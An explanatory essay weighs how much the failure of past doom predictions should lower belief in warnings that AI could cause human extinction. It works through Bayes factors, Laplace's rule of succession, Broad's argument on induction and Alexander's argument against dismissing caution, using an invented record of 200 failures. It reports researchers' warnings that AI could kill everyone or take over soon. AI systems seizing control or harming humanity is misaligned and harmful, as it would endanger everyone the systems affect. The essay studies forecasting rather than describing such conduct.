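# How much the failure of past doom predictions should lower belief in a new one

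## The argument from failed doom predictions and the terms needed to judge it

A doom prediction is a claim that the world will end, or that humanity will die out, by a stated date or soon. People have made such claims for centuries, on religious grounds and later on technological ones, and every one whose date has passed has failed. Many people conclude that the next one will fail too. The strength of this inference depends on how many separate past cases there are and how closely they resemble the new one.

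In autumn 2026, the new doom prediction concerned artificial intelligence. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Welch (2026) reported in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said he personally put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) attributes that month's alarm largely to Coxon's resignation.

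A typical reply is Cal Thomas's column *Will AI cause Doomsday?* (2026), published on 18 September in The Alpena News, a Michigan newspaper. Thomas lists a comet panic of 1910, a hen in Leeds that in 1806 seemed to lay eggs announcing the return of Christ, the radio preacher Harold Camping, who predicted the end as many as 12 times, and the supposed Maya apocalypse of 2012. He concludes that "History suggests we shouldn't put much stock in the latest disaster prediction", though the same sentence also recommends some caution about AI. A month later, the headline of The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) described the end of the world as one of humanity's oldest catch cries. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), by the political scientist John Mueller, compares the new fear with a century of failed forecasts of war.

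Written out, the argument is short:

1. All past doom predictions have failed.
2. The claim that AI will soon destroy humanity is a doom prediction.
3. So that claim will probably fail too.

The first premise looks safe because humanity is still here, but it is less clear which predictions belong on the list of failed dooms. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay on the history of technological doom forecasts, includes a speech that the British politician Stanley Baldwin gave in a 1932 disarmament debate. Baldwin expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, chiefly through attacks from the air. The war came and cities were bombed, but European civilisation survived. Most people would count this as a failed prediction of doom, though Baldwin was partly right and was speaking of Europe, not humanity. Popular lists of failed dooms include many such cases and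 are usually broader than the definition above.

Some predictions also have no result yet. The scenario *AI 2027*, which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote with several others in April 2025, had 2027 as its single most likely year, and its authors' median dates were somewhat later, so it cannot count as a failure in 2026.

The second premise has a larger problem. Camping's prediction failed when the day he named passed, but Hubinger gave a probability. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), who is sceptical of such scenarios, reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has also given probabilities, putting the chance that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three. Somebody who puts the chance at one in five already thinks that humanity will probably survive, so Alexander could accept the argument's conclusion, read literally. Humanity's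 survival would also be only weak evidence against his estimate, because a one-in-five chance of extinction leaves a four-in-five chance of survival.

To count against claims of this kind, the argument must support the stronger conclusion that the chance is far below one in five, or far below 10%. The question is therefore how much to lower the probability.

### What the record might count against

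People draw at least three conclusions from the record of failures, often together. They conclude that the event is improbable, that the forecasters are unreliable, or that the argument for the new claim deserves less trust than it would get on its face. Thomas's column shifts between these conclusions without distinguishing them. He advises readers not to put much stock in a prediction, which is a judgment about a source of information, but later writes that "we probably need not panic," which is a judgment about what will happen.

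The essayist Freddie deBoer writes in *The Rage of the AI Guy* that believers in an imminent rupture in history respond to the record of failed predictions by saying they are smarter than everyone who predicted the end before them, and that everyone before them thought so too. This criticism is fair, because feeling like the exception is very weak evidence if every earlier forecaster felt the same way. But it concerns the forecasters and their confidence, and it would apply equally well if the danger were real.

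Ben Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, a post written for a graduate seminar on forecasting, mostly criticises the argument. Recht complains that computers lend doom forecasts an "illusory objectivity through charts, numbers, and simulations". The precedents are Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which forecast that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which based similar warnings on a computer model called World3. If charts of exponential curves misled people then, a reader has some reason to discount such charts now. Recht also criticises the forecasters, calling the people who warn about AI a "millenarian death cult". The two complaints need separate support, because whether forecasters are sober or cranks doesn't settle whether their model is good.

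One of the three conclusions can be true while another is false. Someone who forecasts rain every day is a useless guide to the weather, but that doesn't make rain tomorrow any less likely than is normal for the season. A bad argument can have a true conclusion. An event can also be very improbable even when the people who study it are careful and reason well, as with a large asteroid hitting the Earth next year.

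Palladium's essay is more careful than most to separate the trend in doom predictions from the reasoning behind each one, which it says readers should evaluate on its own. According to the essay, popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation appeared suddenly after the First World War, not with the Industrial Revolution, and has since moved from new weapons in general to the nuclear bomb, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and then AI. If this history is right, such fears spread for reasons that have little to do with the facts of each case. The popularity of the latest fear is therefore weak evidence for it, though the history does not show whether AI could in fact kill everyone.

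The main views differ over what to conclude from the record of failed predictions. One is that the failures make the event itself very improbable. Another is that they discredit the forecasters but leave the probability of the event roughly where it was. A third is that a long run of survival is poor evidence of safety, because we would see the same run before a disaster that comes without warning. Comparing these views requires a few terms from probability theory.

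### Credence, prior and Bayes factor

A credence is how strongly someone believes a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Alexander's one in five are both credences. Such numbers don't come from a record of past extinctions, but they can be compared with other beliefs. Pinker points out that Alexander's figures make extinction by AI more likely than a prediction market makes Marco Rubio's winning the 2028 Republican nomination.

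A prior is the credence someone holds before counting a particular piece of evidence. It can already reflect other evidence. For example, a credence that takes account of the comet panic and the Maya apocalypse can serve as the prior for weighing a new technical argument about AI. Two people who agree about that argument may still reach very different conclusions because they started with different priors, and much of the dispute over failed predictions is about which prior to start with.

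The Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A factor of 10 means the evidence is ten times as probable if the claim is true. Evidence with a factor of 1 is equally probable either way and should change nobody's mind, and evidence with a factor below 1 counts against the claim.

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

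odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

A prior probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 multiplies those odds by 10, giving 10 to 99. The new probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, which is 10/109, or about 9%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 claims are true, and that a certain kind of evidence turns up for half of the true claims and one in twenty of the false ones, which makes its Bayes factor 10. The evidence then turns up for 50 true claims and 495 false ones, so about 9% of the claims it supports are true. Although the evidence is fairly strong, such a claim is still probably false, because false claims far outnumbered true ones to begin with. With a prior of 50%, the same evidence would have raised the probability to 91%.

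The rule also shows which term each of the three conclusions would change. Distrust of an argument lowers the Bayes factor assigned to it. Suppose somebody gave a chain of reasoning about AI a factor of 10, then learned that similar reasoning had misled people before and cut the factor to 2. A prior of 1% would then rise to about 2% instead of 9%. Distrust of forecasters lowers the Bayes factor assigned to the fact that they issued a warning. If they would have issued it whether or not there was any danger, the factor is 1 and the credence stays at 1%.

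The credence does not fall below 1% in either case, because disregarding a warning only returns the credence to where it stood before the warning. (If a forecaster warned more often when there was no danger, those warnings would have a factor below 1 and would be mildly reassuring.) Otherwise, the failures can lower the credence below its starting point only if they are evidence about the event itself or about how often events of that kind occur. People who say that the record makes doom improbable are committed to the claim that the failures are such evidence, which is much stronger than the claim that doomsayers have a poor reputation.

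### An invented record of 200 failures

Real lists of failed predictions are messy, so this example uses an invented record of 200 doom predictions, all of which failed. The invented record makes the arithmetic easy, but nothing calculated from it is an estimate of the risk from AI.

A trial is one case that could have gone either way and that counts as a single item. The number 200 matters only if it is a number of trials, which is often doubtful in real lists. Camping's 12 predictions came from one man who reinterpreted the same scriptures each time a date passed, so they might count as 12 trials or as something closer to one. The prophetic hen of Leeds is even harder to count as a trial. Its owner wrote on the eggs in corrosive ink and put them back into the hen, and it is hard to see how that prediction tested whether the world would end.

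A reference class is the group of past cases someone uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case, based on how often it occurred in the group. The class could include all 200 predictions, only those about technology, or only those about machines. People disagree about whether the failure of a comet scare has any bearing on a claim about AI.

Suppose for now that all 200 are proper trials in a suitable class. None succeeded, so the observed frequency of success is zero. The true chance of success may still be above zero, just as ten throws of a die may well produce no six. The table gives the probability of 200 failures in a row for several values of the true chance, assuming that it is the same in every trial and that the trials are independent.

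| True chance of success in each trial | Probability of 200 failures in a row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 37% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 5% | 0.004% |

Two hundred failed predictions favor the hypothesis that such predictions never come true over the hypothesis that they come true one time in twenty, by a Bayes factor of more than 28,000. Against a chance of one in a thousand, the factor is only about 1.2. The record is therefore weak evidence on whether such an event is very rare or impossible, and that difference matters for an event as bad as extinction.

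A further defect of a credence of exactly zero is that no evidence can raise it, because zero odds multiplied by any Bayes factor are still zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley warned against such credences under the name of Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Lindley advised keeping a little probability, perhaps one in a million, even for the moon being made of green cheese, since someone who gave it none would remain unconvinced even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

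So the 200 failures must leave a new prediction with some probability above zero, but how much also depends on the prior someone brings to the record. Laplace's rule of succession, the best-known formula for calculating this probability, assumes one particular prior. People who reject that prior can accept every one of the failures and still arrive at a different probability.

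## The view that the record makes a new doom prediction very improbable

Most people who hold this view do no calculation. The bluntest judge AI directly from the list of past failures. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" and AI only the newest of many panics, all of them mistaken. Its examples include a 1964 New Republic article announcing an age of famine, where an age of obesity followed, and writers of the early 1970s who thought the planet, which now has 8 billion people, could not sustain 4 billion. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, calls the current alarm "a toxic mixture of eschatological hysteria and Luddism", and the article's subtitle describes a tech timeline "littered with apocalyptic warnings".

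A record of failed doom predictions cannot by itself show that a new one is very improbable. Whether the fear of AI is well founded depends on facts about AI, which a list of predicted famines that never happened does not provide.

### A low starting point

The political scientist Ryan Briggs (2022) posted a more careful version of this view, *The AI messiah*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people take the dangers of AI very seriously. Briggs asks readers to imagine a man who announces that God is coming to earth. The man does not know when, and says it could be in 100 or 200 years, or later, but it could be in 20. There will be heaven on earth if humanity has prepared, but otherwise everyone will die, or worse.

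Briggs says that most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people want, have the same form. He gives arguments of that form "very close to zero weight", mostly because of "simple base rate reasoning". A base rate here is the share of similar claims that have turned out true, and he writes that "so far all of them have been wrong". He finds it "quite remarkable" that people can accept that a god-like figure failed to appear every other time and still believe they are right this time.

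When readers asked which claims Briggs was counting, he replied that he meant claims that a god-like creature is coming, possibly soon, and that people will flourish or perish depending on what they do before it arrives. That class is wider than claims about one technology and narrower than predictions of any enormous change. Some readers preferred a class that includes disasters that did happen, but Briggs felt that his own was "the natural opening position".

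Specific evidence can change an opening position. Briggs accepted that some people have evidence about AI in particular that persuades them despite the base rate, and told them that was "totally okay". He said he was not trying to talk anyone out of believing that AI may pose a large risk. In a later comment, he was still just as convinced that messianic claims about AI are very likely wrong, but he warned against jumping from that view to "complacency around AI".

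In Bayesian terms, Briggs proposes a low prior and leaves open how much specific evidence could change it. CSIS, with "no basis in fact," treats that question as settled too. Someone who held Briggs's view and someone who held CSIS's could both start from a credence of, say, half of one percent, but only the first would have any reason to read a technical paper on the subject.

Briggs's wording blurs the distinction between leaving a credence unchanged and having a reason for it to be low. Giving an argument no weight only leaves the credence where it was, and his refusal to change his mind much over surveys of experts from the community that makes the claim leaves it about the same. The base rate is what makes the credence low. If claims of this kind have been false every time, a new one, considered only as another member of the class, is probably false too.

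This reasoning is appealing largely because it requires no expertise. Someone who cannot follow an argument about neural networks can still count how many past predictions failed. Many of those predictions presumably also came with arguments that listeners found hard to answer, so failing to find the flaw in the latest argument is little reason to believe it.

### Mueller's list of forecasts

Mueller names many past predictions, mostly from people with established reputations, while Briggs names none. Mueller starts with the fear, which Baldwin voiced, that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Mueller connects this fear with the chemical weapons of the First World War, which armies hardly used in the Second.

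Shortly after the Second World War, the novelist H. G. Wells wrote that the end of everything we call life was "close at hand". The ambassador Joseph Grew, whom Mueller considers normally sensible, called a war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". The historian Arnold Toynbee thought that wars were growing more intense and that 1939–45 had not been the climax. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war", fought with nuclear weapons. In 1982 Jonathan Schell wrote in his best-seller *The Fate of the Earth* that humanity would soon have to choose between ridding the earth of nuclear weapons and sinking into "the final coma".

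Humanity did neither, as Mueller points out, and the Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired. People then became alarmed about Japan, China and international terrorism, and later about AI.

This list is more troubling for AI forecasters than a list of predictions from less credible sources, because Morgenthau and Toynbee were leading scholars who had studied war for decades, and they were confident. Anyone who trusts warnings about AI because they come from eminent, well-informed people has to explain why eminence and knowledge helped so little in these cases.

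The list is a weaker set of trials than it looks, though, because only Wells clearly predicted the end of humanity. Grew and Toynbee predicted war, and Schell offered a choice. The forecasts of nuclear war failed because no such war came, so the forecasters' beliefs about what it would do remain untested. The same is true of the fears Palladium lists, that nuclear explosions would destroy civilisation directly, or that radiation or a nuclear winter would kill the survivors. Failed forecasts of a third world war are evidence about how often great powers go to war, but not evidence that humanity would survive such a war.

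Mueller also offers an explanation for the failures that fits poorly with the simple argument from the base rate. He thinks a New York Times editorial was essentially right that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If earlier dangers were imaginary, a new one of the same kind is probably imaginary too. But if they were real and governments held back, the next prediction will fail only if governments hold back again. They may, and nearly half a century of restraint during the Cold War is some reason for optimism, but it is a poor reason to tell people that there is no danger to restrain.

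### From 200 failures to 1 in 202

The rule of succession gives a way to derive a probability from the record, which neither Briggs nor Mueller does. Sandy Zabell, in *The Rule of Succession* (1989), describes it as the classical attempt to reduce certain kinds of inductive inference (reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones) to pure probability.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace explained the method with a very small example in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. An urn contains two balls, each either white or black. Somebody draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. Either one ball is white or both are, and Laplace treats these two hypotheses as equally probable beforehand. With one white ball, the probability of drawing white twice is 1/4. With two white balls it is 1. The second hypothesis is therefore four times as probable as the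 first after the draws, which gives them probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5. To find the probability of white on the next draw, Laplace averages over the two hypotheses:

(1/5 × 1/2) + (4/5 × 1) = 9/10

The rule of succession applies the same procedure to a longer record, with one hypothesis for every possible chance of success between 0 and 1. For an unbroken record of n failures, the steps are these:

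1. Let p be the chance that a doom prediction comes true. Nobody knows p, but assume that it is the same for every prediction and that, for any given p, the predictions succeed or fail independently of one another.
2. Before looking at the record, spread credence evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1. This is the uniform prior. It puts a probability of 10% on p being below 10%, and a probability of 50% on p being above 50%.
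3. For a given p, one prediction fails with probability 1 − p, so n predictions all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
4. Weight each value of p by that probability, and divide by the total weight, which is 1/(n + 1), so that everything adds up to 1 again. The result is the posterior, meaning the spread of credences after counting the evidence. Its density at p is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ.
5. Average p over the posterior. The integral of p(n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 2), and this is the probability that the next prediction comes true.

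If s of the n predictions had come true, the same steps would give (s + 1)/(n + 2).

The result also follows without calculus. Suppose darts are thrown at random at a line from 0 to 1. The first lands at p. Each prediction then gets its own dart, and comes true if that dart lands to the left of p. After 200 failures, the first dart is the leftmost of 201. The next dart is equally likely to take any of 202 places in the order from left to right, and its prediction comes true only if it lands furthest left, so the probability is 1/202.

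After the invented record of 200 failures, the next prediction therefore has a probability of about 0.5%. That is a twentieth of Hubinger's minimum of 10% for extinction by AI within a decade, and a fortieth of Alexander's lower figure. If the record were real and the assumptions sound, the starting point should be far below the numbers in the news, as people who hold this view claim.

The 0.5% is an average over the possible values of p. In the posterior after 200 failures, p has about an 18% chance of being below one in a thousand and about a 13% chance of being above one in a hundred.

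The probability also falls slowly. It is 1/12 after ten failures, 1/52 after fifty, and 1/1,002 after a thousand. Doubling the number of failures in a long record roughly halves the probability. Someone who gives a new doom prediction a one-in-a-million chance may be right, but the uniform prior yields that figure only after nearly a million failures. With 200 failures, most of that confidence must come from something other than the record.

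The uniform prior is also strange because it gives a doom prediction a probability of one half when there is no record at all. By that rule, the first prediction of the end of the world should have been given even odds. Zabell calls this way of treating ignorance the "Achilles's heel" of the rule. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* notes that the rule follows from assuming ignorance about frequencies, and that the rule does not justify this assumption. Other priors give different probabilities, some of them much lower.

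The philosopher of science John Norton worries more broadly that precise probabilities make sense only where the facts are precise enough to support them. Elsewhere they may be artefacts of an inductive logic that does not suit the problem, and Laplace's rule is an early example. An exact figure like 1/202 is at most as good as the decision to treat a comet scare, a best-seller and a hen's egg as repeated trials of the same process.

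### The sunrise problem

The best-known use of the rule concerns a record with no failures. In 1739 the philosopher David Hume wrote that anyone who called it merely probable that the sun will rise tomorrow would appear ridiculous, even though only experience assures us that it will. Richard Price, a minister and friend of Thomas Bayes, took up the example in his appendix to Bayes's posthumous essay, which Price presented to the Royal Society in 1763. Zabell reads Price's discussion of the example as a reply to Hume.

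Price imagines a person newly brought into the world who watches the sun set on the first night and has no idea whether it will return. After it returns once, the person can give odds of 3 to 1 that its return is more likely than not. The odds rise to 7 to 1 after a second return, 15 to 1 after a third, and about 2^1,000,000 to 1 after a million.

Those enormous odds are for a weak claim, that the chance of another return is better than even. Price's results for the chance itself are more modest, and a million returns support odds of very roughly a million to one. After that many returns, he finds it slightly more probable than not that the true odds on another are at least 1,400,000 to 1, and also slightly more probable than not that they are at most 1,600,000 to 1.

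For the invented record, the answer to Price's easy question is that the odds are 2²⁰¹ − 1 to 1, a 61-digit number, that a doom prediction is more likely to fail than to come true. This does not count against Alexander's view, because his higher figure of one in three is also less than even.

Laplace took history to begin 5,000 years ago, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the odds were 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise again tomorrow. Applied to 200 failed doom predictions, the same formula gives odds of 201 to 1 against the next one. Later writers made fun of Laplace's sunrise figure, often without quoting what he said next, which was that the number is "incomparably greater" for a person who understands what regulates days and seasons and sees that nothing at present can stop it.

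Price had similarly warned that his results assume "a previous total ignorance of nature". Zabell notes that the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan, who popularised Laplace's work in England, called such probabilities "merely minima", because other knowledge can add to them. All three men knew that the calculation was for somebody who knows only the record.

Few people judging a doom prediction are in that position. Anyone who knows that the owner of the hen of Leeds wrote on the eggs can dismiss the prophecy without 200 failures, and should give it less than one chance in 202. Here, as with the sunrise, knowing the cause makes the run more certain to continue. But De Morgan's "minima" holds only where the extra knowledge favours the run. An astronomer who discovered a large body on course to hit the Earth would be less sure of tomorrow's sunrise than Laplace's newcomer, though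 both have the same record of five thousand years of sunrises. Laplace's caveat therefore supports Briggs's treatment of the base rate, as a starting figure to adjust up or down in light of the facts, rather than outright dismissal.

Laplace also described a case in which a record has no value. If heads has come up more often than tails, we may suspect that something in the coin favours heads. But if we change the coin at every throw, "the past can shed no light upon the future". Predictions based on comets, scriptures and computer models seem rather like throws of different coins. The usual defence of using the record is that all these predictions come from people, who keep finding reasons to expect the end. The strength of that defence depends on what the new prediction has in common with the old ones.

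### The next 201 predictions

The 0.5% figure applies only to the next prediction. People who cite the record often want to make the broader claim that such predictions do not come true, which the rule of succession supports much less well.

The darts show why. After 200 failures the first dart is the leftmost of 201. For the next k predictions to fail too, it must still be the leftmost when there are 201 + k darts on the line. A randomly thrown dart has a probability of 1/201 of being the leftmost of 201, and of 1/(201 + k) of being the leftmost of them all. Dividing the second number by the first gives the probability that the run continues, 201/(201 + k). In general, after n failures, the probability of at least one success in the next k trials is

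k/(n + k + 1)

| Further predictions after 200 failures | Probability that at least one comes true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.7% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 201 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 83% |

After 200 failed predictions in a row, there is thus an even chance that at least one of the next 201 will come true. If each prediction's chance stayed at 1/202, that probability would be higher, about 63%. It is only 50% because each further failure would lower the estimate for the predictions after it.

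Both results come from the same posterior, so they are consistent. We can reasonably be very confident that the next prediction will fail and have no confidence that the next few hundred all will. This difference matters more for doom predictions than for most other kinds. A forecaster who is wrong once in 400 times usually has an excellent record, but if even one doom prediction is true, everyone dies.

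If people published 201 new doom predictions next year, the formula behind the table would put the probability that one of them comes true at 50%. Publishing predictions does not make the world more dangerous, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Perhaps the predictions would not be separate trials, or perhaps the uniform prior puts far too much credence on high values of p.

Defenders of the view can fairly raise this objection, since either correction would lower the long-run figure. But treating many predictions as a single trial would also shrink the record of 200 failures, which would raise the figure for the next trial. Choosing a prior that favours low values of p would lower that figure, but the result would then depend in large part on what someone believed before counting any failures, so it could not be credited to the record.

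### Why a long run barely supports "never"

The extreme case is the claim that no doom prediction will ever come true. In *On the Relation between Induction and Probability* (1918), the English philosopher C. D. Broad worked out how little a long run of confirming cases supports a universal claim like this one. He considers a bag with a known number of counters, N, an unknown number of which are white. Every number of white counters from 0 to N is equally probable at the start. Somebody draws m counters without putting any back, and all of them are white.

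Broad finds that the probability that the next counter is white is (m + 1)/(m + 2), exactly as in Laplace's rule, however many counters the bag holds. The probability that every counter in the bag is white is different:

(m + 1)/(N + 1)

The probability that every counter is white depends on how many are in the bag. Suppose the counters represent all the doom predictions people will ever make, and white means failure. If there will be 400 in total, the 200 failures so far give a probability of about 50% that all 400 fail. That probability falls to 20% if the total is 1,000, and to 2% if it is 10,000. In each case, the probability that the next prediction fails is 99.5%.

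Broad was interested in laws of nature such as "all crows are black". However many black crows people have seen, they are a tiny share of all the crows that have lived or will live, so the formula makes the probability of the law "vanishingly small". According to Zabell, Laplace and De Morgan had already derived the same result. Philosophers still took it as a serious setback for attempts to justify induction by probability.

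The calculation also gives a general law a higher probability than real observations would justify, because it assumes what Broad calls a "fair selection", in which every counter in the bag is equally likely to be drawn. Observations of crows cannot meet this condition, since nobody can have seen the crows that hatch after the last observation. Broad compares this to drawing from a bag with a rigid partition that the hand cannot reach past. Europeans had the same problem with swans, having seen only white ones until they reached Australia. Broad then proves that an unfair selection can only make the law less probable than the formula implies.

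The record of doom predictions has such a partition too. Before 1945, people could observe only predictions made in a world without nuclear weapons, and no one has yet observed any from the second half of this century. Broad also requires that the contents of the bag stay the same between draws. If new technology changes the chance that a doom prediction comes true, the early draws give less information about the later ones than the formula assumes.

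Broad did think the argument could play a "modest" part in predicting the next case or the next few, provided those cases were as likely to be observed as the earlier ones. But two years later, in *The Relation between Induction and Probability*, Broad (1920) concluded that the laws of probability and the usual assumptions about equal probabilities are not enough to make anyone confident of a general law, or even of the next few cases. Without some further proposition about nature, he wrote, induction may be no more than "a guessing game in which we have so far had surprising luck".

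Many people find this conclusion hard to accept, because seeing a million black crows and no white ones seems to support the claim that all crows are black. The problem comes from the uniform prior, which spreads credence over infinitely many values of p and gives none to any single value, including zero. The claim that doom predictions can never come true therefore starts with a probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it, as in Lindley's example of the moon being made of green cheese.

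The remedy is to give the general law its own share of the prior probability. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) traces this idea to articles published by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys between 1919 and 1923. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) credits the biologist Haldane with proposing the first specific alternative to Laplace's rule in 1932. With such a prior, a long enough run of failed predictions can make it very probable that such predictions never come true.

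But a person has to assign that credence before counting the failures, and should have a reason for it. Someone who does not believe in God has an obvious reason in the case of prophecies of divine intervention. It is harder to think of a reason why human extinction in general would be impossible, since most species that have ever lived are extinct.

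## The view that the record discredits forecasters but not the event

On the second main view, failed doom predictions are a good reason to stop listening to people who announce the end of the world, but they don't change how likely the danger itself is. In the same way, people who live with a smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast soon ignore it. They have learned that the alarm is unreliable, but a fire tonight is as likely as it would be if they had never installed it.

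### Warnings as testimony

A listener can weigh a warning like any other testimony. The warning's Bayes factor is the probability that the forecaster would give it if disaster were coming, divided by the probability that the forecaster would give it if no disaster were coming (the false alarm rate).

Suppose a listener starts with a credence of 1% that disaster will strike in the coming decade. Forecasters have a 90% chance of issuing a warning if disaster is coming and a 9% chance if it is not. A warning then has a Bayes factor of 10 and raises the listener's credence to about 9%.

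Then the listener studies the record and finds that forecasters warn 90% of the time, whether or not there is danger. The Bayes factor drops to 1, and the credence returns to 1%. It would stay at 1% even if forecasters had warned in every decade.

A list of failed warnings alone cannot show that the false alarm rate is high. That rate is the share of safe periods in which somebody gave a warning, and the list leaves out the periods without one. All 200 warnings in the invented record were false. If they fell in 200 different years, out of 222 safe years in all, the false alarm rate was 90% a year. If there were 2,222 safe years, it was 9%. The record also contains no disaster, so it cannot show how often forecasters would see a real one coming. Newspaper columns about failed prophets leave out the years without a prophecy, so they cannot settle how strong a new warning is as evidence.

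How much a warning should change belief depends heavily on who gives it. Somebody is always predicting the end of the world, so learning only that somebody is doing it again has a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1. A warning from someone who rarely gives them can be stronger evidence. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*, mentions reasons both to trust and to doubt the AI researchers who raised the alarm that November. They know the technology and watch for signs of trouble, which should make them more likely to notice a real danger. But some of them work for nonprofits that need to raise money, and urgency helps with that even when there is no danger.

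Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, presumes that the researchers mean what they say, and is puzzled by how calmly they say it. Most people who thought there was at least a 10% chance of extinction next year would be frantic. The calm may well lose the researchers an audience. But being sure of their sincerity rules out only one source of false alarms. Morgenthau presumably meant what he said about a third world war, which did not happen.

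Several warnings can count for little more than one if they share a source. Three independent warnings with a Bayes factor of 10 each would raise a credence of 1% to 91%. But many of the forecasts of November 2026 were reactions to a single report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems (Mowshowitz 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). If the same report alarms three people, their warnings amount to something closer to one, and the listener's credence should be closer to 9%.

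The past can push the credence below its starting point in one way. Years in which nothing happened can be evidence that the event is rare. Suppose someone gives even odds to two theories, one that a danger strikes in 1% of years and the other that it strikes in 0.01% of years. A hundred years without a disaster have a probability of 37% on the first theory and 99% on the second, so they lower the credence in the first from 50% to 27%, and the chance of disaster in the next year from about 0.5% to about 0.28%.

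A hundred years without the disaster should lower belief in it by the same amount whether or not anyone predicted it. But only years when the disaster could have happened count, and a new technology has had few of them.

### Alexander's argument against dismissing caution

Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* is about how much such quiet periods should reassure anyone. Alexander imagines a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor advises against going any higher, but the patient takes 250 mg and then 500 mg without harm. The patient then calls the doctor a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

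Alexander concludes that the doctor's warnings did not fail when the smaller doses proved harmless, because the doctor had said only that harm was bound to come at some dose and might come at the next one. Taken literally, this is a little too strong, as his own arithmetic shows. He considers the fear that Vladimir Putin would respond to American arms deliveries to Ukraine with a tactical nuclear weapon. Under one theory, each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike, and under a rival theory it has no chance. If three new types arrive without a strike, the probability of that outcome is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94%, under the first theory and 100% under the second. Someone who started with even odds between the theories would therefore lower their credence in the first, but only from 50% to 48.5%.

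The more confidently a forecaster predicts disaster, the more credibility they lose when it doesn't happen. After each uneventful trial, the odds that the forecaster is right, relative to a rival who sees no risk, are multiplied by the probability the forecaster gave to nothing happening. Someone who gave disaster a 2% chance keeps 98% of those odds, while someone who gave it a 98% chance keeps only 2%. The table shows the resulting probability that the forecaster is right, starting from 50%.

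| Risk stated for each trial | After 1 quiet trial | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 47% | 42% | 26% |
| 20% | 44% | 34% | 10% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

Cautious forecasters lose trust slowly as the disasters they warn of fail to happen. If a forecaster had given each of the 200 predictions in the invented record a 2% chance of coming true, credence in that forecaster would by now have fallen from 50% to below 2%.

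Alexander also discusses a case in which it seems right to stop listening. An imaginary commentator called Penny Panic warns before every election that the Republicans will cancel elections and rule as dictators if they win. They win, and it doesn't happen. Suppose the listener's own estimate was 0.00001% per term, Penny's is 90%, and the listener at first thinks the two are equally likely to be right. Averaging them gives the listener a starting estimate of 45%. After three Republican wins without a dictatorship, the credence that Penny is right falls from 50% to 0.1%, and the estimate for the next term falls to 90% of that, or 0.09%. Further failed warnings would bring it down to practically the original 0.00001%, but not much lower, because someone with such a low estimate already expected each term to pass without a dictatorship.

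The same rule applies to predictions about the death of Fidel Castro, the long-lived Cuban leader. A pundit who wrongly predicts that Castro is about to die gives no reason to think he will live forever. The listener should go back to the actuarial table, which gives the chance of dying at each age.

But unlike Penny's, that chance rises every year. An event's hazard is the probability that it happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. A pundit who wrongly announced Castro's death when Castro was 80 and again when he was 85 had lost all credibility, yet Castro was more likely to die at 86 than at 80. Alexander sees the drug the same way, because the danger grows with the dose.

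Alexander admits making this mistake himself. In 2024 he dismissed worries about President Joe Biden's mental decline because people had made the same accusation in 2020 and 2022, and Biden had seemed to prove them wrong. Alexander puts the chance that a man of that age develops dementia at about 4% a year, so after two years of not paying attention, there was an 8% chance that something had changed, even if the earlier accusations were unfair.

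Under this reasoning, a false warning can still be discredited if the doctor says in advance how likely each dose is to be lethal. Otherwise, the doctor can always say that the next dose is the dangerous one. Suppose the doctor is 95% sure that the drug kills at some dose up to 2,000 mg, considers every dose in that range equally likely to be the threshold, and gives a 5% chance that the drug is harmless throughout the range.

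| Largest dose survived | Credence that some dose up to 2,000 mg is lethal | Next dose | Chance that it kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 100 mg | 5% |
| 100 mg | 95% | 250 mg | 7% |
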